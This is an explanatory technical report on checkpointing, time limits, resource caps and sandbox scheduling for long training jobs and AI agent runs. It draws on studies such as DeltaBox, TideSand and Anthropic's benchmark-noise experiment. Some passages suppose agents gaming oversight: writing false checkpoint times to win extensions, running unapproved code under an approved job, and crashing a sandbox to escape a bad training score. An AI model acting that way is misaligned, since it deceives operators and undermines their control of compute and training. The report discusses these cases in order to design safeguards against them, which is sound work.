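If saving takes 5 minutes and a failure occurs every 600 minutes, the best interval between saves is √6,000, or about 77 minutes. Saving then takes 6.5% of the time and lost work another 6.5%, for an overhead of about 13%. If each restart takes 10 minutes, restarting adds another 1.7%.

The job doesn't have to hit the best interval exactly. Halving or doubling it raises the overhead from 13% to about 16%.

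Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived this formula when operators mostly relied on rules of thumb. For his example, an IBM computer that failed about every 15 hours and needed 15 seconds to save, the formula gives an interval of 21 minutes. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, derived a more exact formula that also allows for failures during a restart. It gives about 74 minutes for the earlier example. Daly also found that restart time adds to the total run time but doesn't change the best interval.

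### When the approximation fails

Young's formula assumes that a save takes far less time than the average gap between failures. Daly tested this assumption with simulations in which a save took 5 minutes and a restart took 10. The simple model predicted the total running time well when there was a failure every 24 hours, but failed completely when there was one every 15 minutes. Daly's formula still matched the simulations at that higher failure rate.

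Cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time may come close to this case. *GoCkpt* (2025) cites a cluster of 64 such machines where training failed 127 times in 24 hours, or about every 11 minutes. If each save takes 5 minutes, the simple formula gives an overhead of 94%, a sign that the job needs faster saves or different machines.

Real failures also aren't independent. Young himself noted that they cluster, because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". An agent that keeps restarting a job with the same bug would produce such a cluster, and no checkpoint interval would help.

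Errors that aren't detected immediately are harder to plan for. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) finds that if detection takes longer than the normal checkpoint interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) treats the delay as a fixed loss of time per failure, which leaves Young's interval unchanged. Either way, the job should keep several checkpoints, since the newest may already contain the error.

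### Save times and failures in recent runs

Saves in recent large runs take seconds, so the 5 minutes in the example is high for a well-tuned job. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how the developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, cut the save time from 269 seconds to 30. Their software had been regenerating the same description of the model at every save, so they stored it instead.

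Saving fell from 2.43% of Ling-1T's training time to 0.82%, or about a third of its earlier share, even though each save took only a ninth as long. This is probably because the developers also began saving about three times as often, as Young's formula recommends when the time per save falls to a ninth.

| Source | GPUs | Time per save | Time between unexpected stops | Interval between saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
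| Lablup | 480 | 18–32 seconds, estimated from storage traffic | 56 hours | 2.2 hours for most of the run |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 2,016 in speed tests | 30 seconds | Not given | 48 minutes |
| *Apertus* | Up to 4,096 | A few seconds | A few hours | 250 steps, or about 24 minutes at full speed |

Lablup calculates that the best interval between checkpoints would have been 45 minutes, a third of the one in use. Saving checkpoints and lost work took up only 2.2% of the time at the longer interval, compared with about 1.3% at 45 minutes. Loading the data and checkpoint after a stop took 33 minutes on average, which adds about 1%.

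Failures become more frequent as jobs grow. According to *SPARe* (2026), earlier measurements showed that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs in jobs with more than 32. Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) estimates a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

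These failure rates are fairly similar when measured in GPU-hours. Lablup's cluster had an abnormal stop about every 27,000 GPU-hours and Meta's had one about every 51,000, while the estimate for 100,000 GPUs works out to one every 30,000. At those rates, a job on 64 GPUs would run for roughly 18 to 33 days between failures, so a daily time limit would stop it far more often than faulty hardware. The time limit may therefore be the main cause of interruptions for the modest jobs that an operator is likely to let an agent start.

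### What an announced limit costs

When a time limit is announced in advance, a job prepared for it loses the time it takes to save once and restart once. If saving takes *C* minutes, restarting takes *R* minutes and the limit is *L* minutes, the overhead is (*C* + *R*)/*L*. If saving and restarting take 15 minutes in total, the overhead is about 1% with a 24-hour limit and about 6% with a 4-hour limit.

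The next job may also have to wait in the queue. Suppose a run needs 30 days of actual training and waits two hours before each new job:

| Time limit | Jobs needed | Saving and restarting | Waiting between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 31 | About 8 hours | 60 hours |
| 4 hours | 192 | 48 hours | 382 hours |

Under the 4-hour limit, the run spends almost 16 days in the queue, which delays the result but uses no GPU-hours. The Salamandra developers had this problem after their new cluster opened to other users, because every new job then had to wait for enough free machines.

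A restart can take much longer than 10 minutes. *BootSeer* (2025) divides it into finding machines, loading the software image, setting up the environment and initialising the program. Setting up communication between the GPUs also takes time, up to 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs according to *FFTrainer* (2025). At Lablup's average loading time of 33 minutes, loading would take up 2.3% of a 24-hour limit and about 14% of a 4-hour limit.

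### Warning signals and faster saving

An announced time limit helps a job only if the job acts on it. The Apertus team had Slurm send each job a signal a few minutes before its time limit so that it could save a checkpoint and exit. The signal has to come early enough for the job to finish its current step and save the checkpoint. Slurm usually waits 30 seconds between sending the termination signal and killing the job, which would be too short for a 5-minute save.

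When a training job has several parts, all of them need warning of a shutdown. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) describes how Google does this. When one part receives notice that it is about to shut down, it alerts a controller, which passes the notice to the rest. Each part finishes its outstanding work, and the part that has to stop exits after the job's progress is saved. The controller delays the next round of training until that part has restarted.

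A training run needs regular saves even if it gets a warning before it is stopped. *Argus* (2026) compared saving on a warning with saving at fixed intervals, using a small artificial job that a test program killed at random. When kills came every two minutes on average, a job that saved only after a two-minute notice wasted almost as much work as an unprotected one. Saving at fixed intervals avoided nearly all of the waste.

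Asynchronous saving reduces the time that GPUs sit idle. The job copies its state into CPU memory, then continues training while another process writes the copy to storage. In Young's formula, *C* then covers only the pause for copying, so the job can save more often. GoCkpt shortens this pause further by spreading the copying over several training steps.

The copy needs memory, though. On Lablup's cluster, 48 of the 60 training machines each set aside about 48 GB for it. An operator who bases a memory cap on the job's usage between saves could set the cap too low.

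*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It keeps backups on other machines in the same job, chosen so that a machine and its backup are unlikely to fail together. This protects against a broken machine, but the backups may be lost if a time limit ends the whole job and clears every machine. Before an announced stop, the job should write a checkpoint to storage that will remain after the job ends.

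### Requeueing and extensions

After a job stops, a person or a program has to submit the next one. The Salamandra team at first did this by hand after every error, and recommends Slurm's job dependencies to reduce the work. In the Apertus run, each job submitted the next one after passing a start-up check, and a Slurm setting kept the new job waiting until the current one ended.

An agent's chain of jobs can continue forever even if every job obeys the 24-hour limit. The operator has to limit the whole chain with a GPU-hour budget and a final end date.

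The chain also needs a maximum number of failed restarts, because unlimited retries could waste the budget. Lablup recorded 12 chains of automatic retries with 73 attempts in total, and only a third of the chains got training running again. Manual recovery succeeded in 12.5% of cases and had a longer median downtime, 3.3 hours compared with 1.9, but the samples are small and people may have handled the harder failures.

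A scheduler can sometimes avoid the restart by giving a job a little more time. Jakobsche, Simsek and colleagues built a program that does this from outside the job, with administrator access to Slurm (*An Autonomy Loop for Dynamic HPC Job Time Limit Adjustment*, 2025). Each job writes the time of every completed checkpoint to a file. The program predicts when the next checkpoint will finish and compares that time with the deadline. It can then extend the limit until that checkpoint is complete, or end the job right after its last useful checkpoint so that other jobs can start.

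The researchers tested 773 artificial jobs modelled on a supercomputer's records, with each hour shortened to one minute. Of these, 109 saved checkpoints and reached their time limit.

| Policy | Checkpoints completed | Change in total processor time | Change in average wait, weighted by job size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 327 | – | – |
| End early | 327 | −1.3% | −1.6% |
| Always extend | 436 | +1.7% | +1.5% |
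| Extend only if no other job has to wait longer | 374 | About zero | −1.0% |

All three adjustments cut the work lost between the last checkpoint and the deadline by about 95%. The result depends on the setup, because the researchers deliberately chose a save interval that didn't fit the time limit. The jobs also did no real computing, so their checkpoints always arrived on schedule.

Slurm has a simpler setting that gives every job extra time, but Jakobsche and colleagues point out that this includes jobs that are stuck. Their own program has a different weakness if an agent controls the job, because the agent could write new times to the file without saving anything. A supervisor should check that a new checkpoint exists in storage before it grants an extension, and should limit the total extra time a job can receive.

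### When one worker exceeds its limit

A large job usually runs one or more worker processes on each machine. In most large training systems, the workers combine their results at every step, so the job can advance only while all of them are working. If the kernel kills one worker for exceeding its memory cap, the job stalls because the others keep waiting for that worker's result.

Wan and colleagues report that a hung training job writes nothing to its logs until a communication timeout expires, after 30 or 60 minutes. On 480 GPUs, a 30-minute wait wastes 240 GPU-hours. The whole job then has to restart from its last checkpoint because of one process on one machine.

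Wan and colleagues collected incidents from about 778,000 training jobs at ByteDance over three months. Machines running out of main memory accounted for 10.1% of the incidents, and hung jobs for 9.9%. The figures don't separate memory failures caused by a cap from those where the machine was actually full.

Because a control group only covers processes on one machine, the supervisor or scheduler has to watch for a killed worker and stop the others immediately. Acting at a soft memory threshold is better, because every worker is still running and the job can save before it stops.

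Some systems let the remaining workers continue when a machine fails. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* divides the job into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model, and rebuilds only the group with the failed machine. With a failure every 18 minutes, a full restart of 10 minutes would leave 44% of the time for training. Rebuilding one group takes 3 minutes and raises that share to 80%.

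*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) tested a looser arrangement across three supercomputers, where a whole site could leave when its time ran out. Each site held a lease on blocks of training data, and the system reassigned unfinished blocks when a site left. After four departures, it had reassigned 1.2% of the blocks and lost none. However, the model was worse at predicting text than one trained in a single place, and the researchers tried only one small model.

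### Should trusted long jobs be exempt?

For the Apertus team, the cluster's operators extended the time limit to 48 hours, set up a separate queue for large jobs, and kept spare machines available for restarts.

Queueing a very large job leaves machines idle that others could be using, which is a good argument for such exemptions. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) simulated a cluster that reserved more than 1,200 machines for a training job due to start four hours later. The share of machines in use fell from 90% to below 50% as the scheduler emptied them. If a time limit sends such a job back to the queue every day and other jobs take its machines, the scheduler has to empty them again each time.

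Savings on restarts alone are smaller. Moving from a 24-hour to a 48-hour limit removes one save and restart every two days. With 4,096 GPUs and 15 minutes per stop, that saves 1,024 GPU-hours. But a run that has gone wrong can continue for another day, which would waste about 98,000 GPU-hours. If more than about one in 96 of these extra days went to a broken or hijacked run, the exemption would waste more GPU time than it saved.

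That calculation assumes nobody checks the job between stops. It also shows the basic problem with exemptions: they remove a limit from the jobs that can waste the most.

Many long runs may not need an exemption. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that took 28 runs over ten days because of failures and repeated code changes. The average run lasted less than nine hours, so a 24-hour limit would rarely have interrupted one. Lablup's longest session, by contrast, lasted 9.3 days. A daily limit would have forced nine restarts and added about five hours of loading, or 2% of the session's length.

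I think an operator should exempt a particular job from the time limit, rather than an agent or its account. A person can review the training code, the budget and the end date, and the supervisor can then run a copy of the code that the agent can't edit. Otherwise the agent could get approval for one program and run another on the same GPUs.

The supervisor can still check an exempt job daily to confirm that new checkpoints are arriving and that the model's error is behaving as expected. The exemption can also expire unless a person renews it, with a warning beforehand so that the job can save its progress.

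## What limits cost long agent runs

A training job can save its progress in a few files, but an agent's progress is spread over a conversation, a set of files and the programs it has started. A supervisor that kills the agent at a limit may destroy all of these. Even when a limit kills nothing, a slow tool call can give the agent a wrong measurement, and a tight memory cap can lower its benchmark score.

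### What a killed agent loses

Suppose an agent has spent three hours on a bug in an online shop. It has a 200-message conversation, unfinished changes in four files, a test database full of sample orders, and a debugger paused at the faulty line. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, deleting the sandbox destroys all of this.

Zheng and colleagues describe three drawbacks of killing and restarting an agent. It has to start up again, which took 31% to 48% of total task time in their runs. It loses the model's accumulated context, which they say "cannot be checkpointed or migrated". The rerun may also take a different path, since their agent solved one task in three different ways.

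A killed agent loses its conversation only if the harness kept it solely in memory or saved it in a sandbox that the supervisor then deleted. A harness can avoid this by writing each message to durable storage as it arrives, as Claude Code does on disk for its background sessions. A new harness can then load the messages and send them to the model, which continues from there.

A saved conversation also makes a different path less of a problem, because the agent still has its earlier findings. (A new path isn't always a loss anyway, since an agent that was stuck may do better on a second attempt.)

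But the conversation may no longer match the sandbox. The agent in the example would read in the conversation that its test database is running, when the new sandbox has none, and might look for a bug in the connection. The harness should notify the agent that the sandbox has restarted and list the processes that are gone.

| What the agent may lose | How to keep it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
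| Conversation | Write each message to storage outside the sandbox | It may mention processes that no longer exist |
| Files | Commit them, copy them or save the whole disk | The kill may interrupt a write |
| Running processes | Save their memory, or record the commands that start them | Connections to other machines may have closed |
| Knowledge of remote actions | Record each request and its result | The agent may repeat a request whose reply never arrived |

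### Restoring files and processes together

Many agents can already undo changes to files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands run their control program on the host and use Git to reset the code in the sandbox. The conversation on the host survives the reset, but Git can't restore a running process.

Restoring only the files can leave them inconsistent with running processes. For example, if a server has loaded a settings file that the agent edited, it keeps the edited settings in memory after the supervisor restores the old file. Restoring only the server causes the opposite mismatch, because the server then works with files that have changed since the save.

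DeltaBox saves process memory and file data at the same moment, after the agent finishes an action and while it waits for the model. It saves only what has changed. In the recorded runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, one step changed an average of 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

To save files, DeltaBox makes the current layer of changes read-only and adds an empty layer on top for later changes. To restore them, it switches back to the earlier set of layers. To save a process, it creates a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. It also writes the process to disk in the background. If the process has several threads or children, DeltaBox relies on the disk version, which includes all of them.

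Dong and colleagues tested this on recorded attempts at coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms, while the agent waits for the model | 1.86 ms |
| E2B's sandbox software, run on the researchers' machines | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copying files and repeating earlier commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 seconds |

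Any of these is fast enough for an agent that reaches a time limit once a day. Speed matters more for agents that search by trying one approach, going back and trying another. Fast saves also make it practical to save after every action, so that a kill loses only one action's work. An agent that takes 200 actions would wait about three and a half minutes in total for E2B's saves, but hardly at all for DeltaBox's.

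DeltaBox is less suited to a lifetime limit on the sandbox because it keeps its saves inside the virtual machine. A supervisor that deletes the machine also deletes the saves unless it copies them out first. Keeping every frozen copy also increased memory use 4.7-fold within 28 saves, so an operator with a tight memory cap would have to limit how many DeltaBox keeps.

Restoring a sandbox also doesn't undo changes the agent made outside it. If the agent added an order to a remote database after the last save, the order stays there, and the restored agent may add it again. Dong and colleagues note that preventing this requires help from the remote service.

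### How an 11-day project could fit shorter limits

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude Code to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days and about 50 workflows. Each workflow was a loop that gave tasks to several agents, and up to 64 agents ran at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes both Claude Code and the model he used.

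The project took 11 days, so a 24-hour limit on the whole project would have stopped it ten times. No single agent had to run that long, because the workflows divided the work into pieces. They split the 535,496 lines of Zig by file for the translation, then split about 16,000 compiler errors by crate (the unit in which Rust compiles code) and the failing tests by test file. For each piece, one agent wrote the code, two looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections.

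The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* says translating the 1,448 files took about two days. If the 64 agents worked in groups of four, each group translated about 90 files, or one every 32 minutes. A one-hour limit per agent would have been enough for an average file. Sumner doesn't publish times for individual files, though, and the largest probably took much longer.

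When work is divided this way, killing an agent loses at most the piece it was working on. The loop that hands out the work has to run longer than the agents, or at least keep a list of finished pieces in storage. Much of the Bun project's state was already in files. The agents followed a written translation guide, saved their code as Git commits and took compiler errors from a list on disk.

The project also finished despite several interruptions. About two minutes into the first full translation run, agents started undoing each other's work with Git commands. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions and resume the run. Later the machine crashed several times. He doesn't say how much work each crash destroyed.

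Separate sandboxes would have prevented the trouble with Git, but the machine's disk couldn't hold 64 copies of Bun's repository, so the agents shared four. Dividing a project among many agents can make it easier to finish on time but harder to stay within storage limits.

Bun's tests also show that an ordinary cap can break legitimate work. Some tests start about 10,000 processes, use up all the machine's network connections or write gigabytes to disk. A cap of 200 processes would make the tests that start thousands of processes fail even if the code were correct. Sumner used control groups to limit memory and processor time during the tests, but the machine still ran out of disk space.

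At list prices, the model use cost about $165,000, or $15,000 a day. Few operators would give an agent that budget at the start, but they could approve it in stages. Sumner first tried the translation on three files. He also monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, so the project isn't evidence that agents can do such work unattended.

### Why too few cores mislead an agent

Some agents have to measure how fast a program runs. Suppose the current version takes 10 seconds on eight cores, and the agent writes a new version that would take 8 seconds on the same cores. While the new version runs, other sandboxes take half the cores, and it finishes in 16 seconds. The agent concludes that the new version is slower and discards it.

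A useless change can just as easily appear to double the speed if the old version runs while the machine is busy and the new one runs after the load has dropped. The agent gets no error message in either case. Repeating the measurement may not help if the machine stays busy for several minutes.

A fixed cap of four cores would do less harm, because both versions would run under the same conditions. It could still favour the wrong version if the agent is writing for a machine with 32 cores.

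*TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses the term tool-call fidelity for how well a shared sandbox preserves a call's results and running time. An operator can get high fidelity by reserving each sandbox's full allowance, but most of that allowance then sits idle while agents wait for their models. In one of the paper's tests with full reservation, the machine averaged 23% processor use over six hours.

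That waste matters more as models get cheaper. Li and colleagues calculated the cost of running three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Processors and memory for the sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model. The calculation left out tasks that need GPUs.

### How TideSand schedules tool calls

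TideSand lets the sandboxes' combined allowances exceed the machine's capacity, then controls when their tool calls start. The harness sends its model requests through a proxy. When a response contains a shell command, the proxy can hold it until enough cores are free. The agent can't distinguish this wait from a slow model response, and the wait isn't counted in the command's running time. File reads and edits don't have to wait for free cores.

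The scheduler estimates how many cores a command will need from the highest peak in the sandbox's last three heavy calls. If the estimate is at least half the sandbox's limit, the scheduler reserves the whole limit. It releases the command only if:

*U* + *P* + *r* ≤ 0.7 × *C*

*U* is the number of cores in use, *C* is the number of cores the machine has, and *r* is the new command's reservation. *P* accounts for commands released in the last 10 seconds that haven't yet reached their expected use.

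On a machine with 50 cores, the total must stay at or below 35. If 24 cores are in use, recent commands should soon need 4 more (*P*), and the next command reserves 8, the total is 36, so the command waits. If the total left out *P*, ten commands arriving in the same second could all start on the same free cores. A similar rule applies to memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and the processor.

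**Swapping.** Memory is harder to share because a sandbox's data stays in memory even while the agent waits for the model. When the machine's memory is more than 90% full, TideSand picks waiting sandboxes, starting with those using the most memory, and has the kernel move 80% of their memory to disk. When the model's response arrives, the proxy holds it while the kernel reads the data back.

This works well if the sandbox is idle during the wait. But TideSand doesn't stop the sandbox's processes, so a preview server or a background training job would slow down sharply once its memory had been moved to disk. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for sandboxes with busy background processes.

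TideSand can roll back commands that use more resources than the scheduler expected. It saves the whole sandbox before a few of the heaviest commands, while the agent is waiting for the model. If processor use or memory traffic stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, TideSand stops whichever of these commands most exceed their reservations. It then restores the saved sandboxes and reruns the commands when there is room.

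In the tests, TideSand saved the sandbox before fewer than 3% of calls and rolled back fewer than 0.5%. Saving the sandbox and repeating work added less than 2% to processor use. But a command that sends an email before the rollback will send it again when it reruns, so an operator should exclude commands with outside effects.

### TideSand's results

Li and colleagues recorded Claude Code working with two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They used 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks: AlgoTune (making numerical programs faster), Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Terminal-Bench Science (data analysis and simulation). They then replayed the recordings on one machine, with 56 cores and 112 GiB of memory for the sandboxes. The replay executed the commands again but took the model's responses from the recordings.

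Li and colleagues counted a call as faithful if it took less than 10% longer than the slowest of five runs with reserved resources. They included only calls that normally take at least a second.

TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation, with similar fidelity. At similar throughput, its fidelity was 7% to 44% higher than with simpler ways of sharing the machine. The advantage was largest for AlgoTune with Sonnet, where a sandbox's peak processor use was 25 times its average.

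Li and colleagues also tested a version of Zheng and colleagues' controller, and between 52% and 84% of its calls were faithful. Slowing a command can save it from being killed, but it also makes the running time wrong. However, the comparison puts the controller at a disadvantage because this version couldn't give each call its own control group, and a recorded agent can't act on the controller's messages.

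To measure the effect on scores, Li and colleagues took programs that Sonnet had written for 32 AlgoTune tasks and scored the same programs again under different conditions:

| Condition during scoring | Average change from the score with reserved resources | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved resources, second run | +1% | 5% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |
| Simple sharing, with new sandboxes admitted by current use | +77% | 278% |

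The reported 19-fold fall in error is a fall in the average from 77% to 4%. The comparison is fragile because increases and decreases partly cancel out in an average. The 77% also has a standard error of about 49 percentage points, given a standard deviation of 278% over 32 tasks. The fall in the standard deviation, from 278% to 14%, is better evidence that TideSand makes scores more reliable.

The standard deviation of TideSand's error is nearly three times that of a second run with reserved resources, though Li and colleagues call the two errors "almost indistinguishable". An operator who needs precise timings should therefore still reserve a machine for the final measurement.

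The experiment can't measure how often wrong timings lead an agent to a worse program, because a recorded agent issues the same commands whatever the results. The throughput figures cover only the time until 80% of a run's tool calls are complete, so they leave out the longest waits. The tests included no GPU sandboxes. Li and colleagues suggest adding them later, but saving a program's GPU state along with its ordinary memory requires support from the GPU's driver.

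Delaying commands can also leave an agent less time to work under a lifetime limit. If the supervisor counts the waiting time, an agent with a one-hour limit could spend 20 minutes of it in the queue. To avoid this, the supervisor can extend the limit by the time the proxy held the agent's commands.

### How resource caps change benchmark scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that ran live agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, using the same Claude model and harness throughout. The settings ranged from the strictest, which gave each task exactly its recommended resources and killed the container if it exceeded them, to one with no cap.

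| Resources allowed | Tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within random variation |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 percentage points |

Raising the cap to three times the recommendation kept many attempts from being killed but hardly changed the score, because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4. The extra resources let agents use methods that the cap had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

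On one task, which required fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing Python's standard data-science packages. Under a tight memory cap, the container ran out of memory before the agent wrote any code. Other AI models wrote the calculations themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needed far less memory. The cap therefore affected which AI model appeared more capable.

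The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the score rose by 1.54 percentage points with five times the memory. That is less than the usual variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run was used.

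Repeating a benchmark many times averages out random variation, but a tight memory cap shifts the score in the same direction each time. The repeated runs therefore only give a more precise measurement of performance under that cap.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher threshold for killing the task. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the guarantee removed most unnecessary kills without measurably changing the score. Other benchmarks may need a different ratio, so their developers should test several and publish the one they use.

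### When training treats a kill as failure

If the kernel kills an agent's test command during reinforcement learning and no solution arrives, the scoring program may give the same zero as for a wrong answer. Training then makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did, even if its approach was sound.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents often crashed their environments by accident during training. DeepSeek's developers count these attempts as failed and send a "repercussion" signal to the training software. This penalty is reasonable if the agent caused the crash, but it has nothing to do with the agent's behaviour if another sandbox used up the machine's memory.

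Suppose an approach succeeds with probability *s* when nothing interrupts it, and the kernel kills it with probability *k*. If a kill scores zero and a success scores one, the average reward is:

(1 − *k*) × *s*

When enough memory is available, an approach that uses large packages might succeed 60% of the time and a leaner one 50%. If the kernel kills a quarter of the large-package attempts and none of the lean ones, the average rewards are 0.45 and 0.50. Training would then favour the lean approach, although it solves fewer tasks when memory is sufficient. The lean approach has the higher average reward whenever *k*, the share of large-package attempts killed, exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 17%.

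If kills are equally common for both approaches, the better one still succeeds more often, but the agent has fewer successes to learn from. Kills bias the comparison when they depend on how much memory an approach uses, as they do under a memory cap.

This bias is useful if the finished agent will work under the same cap, but harmful if the cap was only a convenient setting on the training cluster. Anthropic's experiment measured only the scores of finished models, so it doesn't show how much a cap changes what a model learns.

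If killed attempts were left out of training, an agent about to fail could avoid a bad score by crashing its sandbox, and training might strengthen that habit. The supervisor should instead record the cause of each kill. If the agent's control group had reached its own cap, the attempt can count as a failure. If the machine ran out of memory while the group was below its cap, the training software can discard the score and run the attempt again.

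Rewards for speed need more care, because competition for shared resources can distort them even when no process is killed. The scoring errors in Li and colleagues' AlgoTune test would become errors in the reward. A developer could let agents share a machine while they write code, then measure the final programs on reserved cores.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends partly on which limit the agent has reached. A shortage of cores or memory may pass within seconds, so it makes sense to delay or slow the work. An exhausted budget or an expired lifetime won't recover by itself, so the supervisor has to stop the agent, and the main choice is whether to save its state first.

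If the operator suspects misuse, the supervisor should freeze the processes first, as in the stop procedure.

| Response | Loss it prevents | Cost it imposes |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a command before it starts | Kills and wrong timings on a crowded machine | The agent waits, and the command may still need more than expected |
| Slow a running command | Loss of the running process and its unsaved work | Timings become wrong, the command may time out, and a program that needs more memory than exists still can't finish |
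| Freeze the processes | Further computation and memory growth during an investigation | Memory and GPUs stay occupied, and network connections may time out |
| Save a checkpoint, then stop | Loss of the files and processes in the checkpoint, and of the conversation if it is included | Saving takes time and storage, and the restored agent may repeat actions on other machines |
| Kill the processes | Further use of the machine's processors, memory and GPUs | The agent loses all unsaved work, and training may count the kill as its failure |
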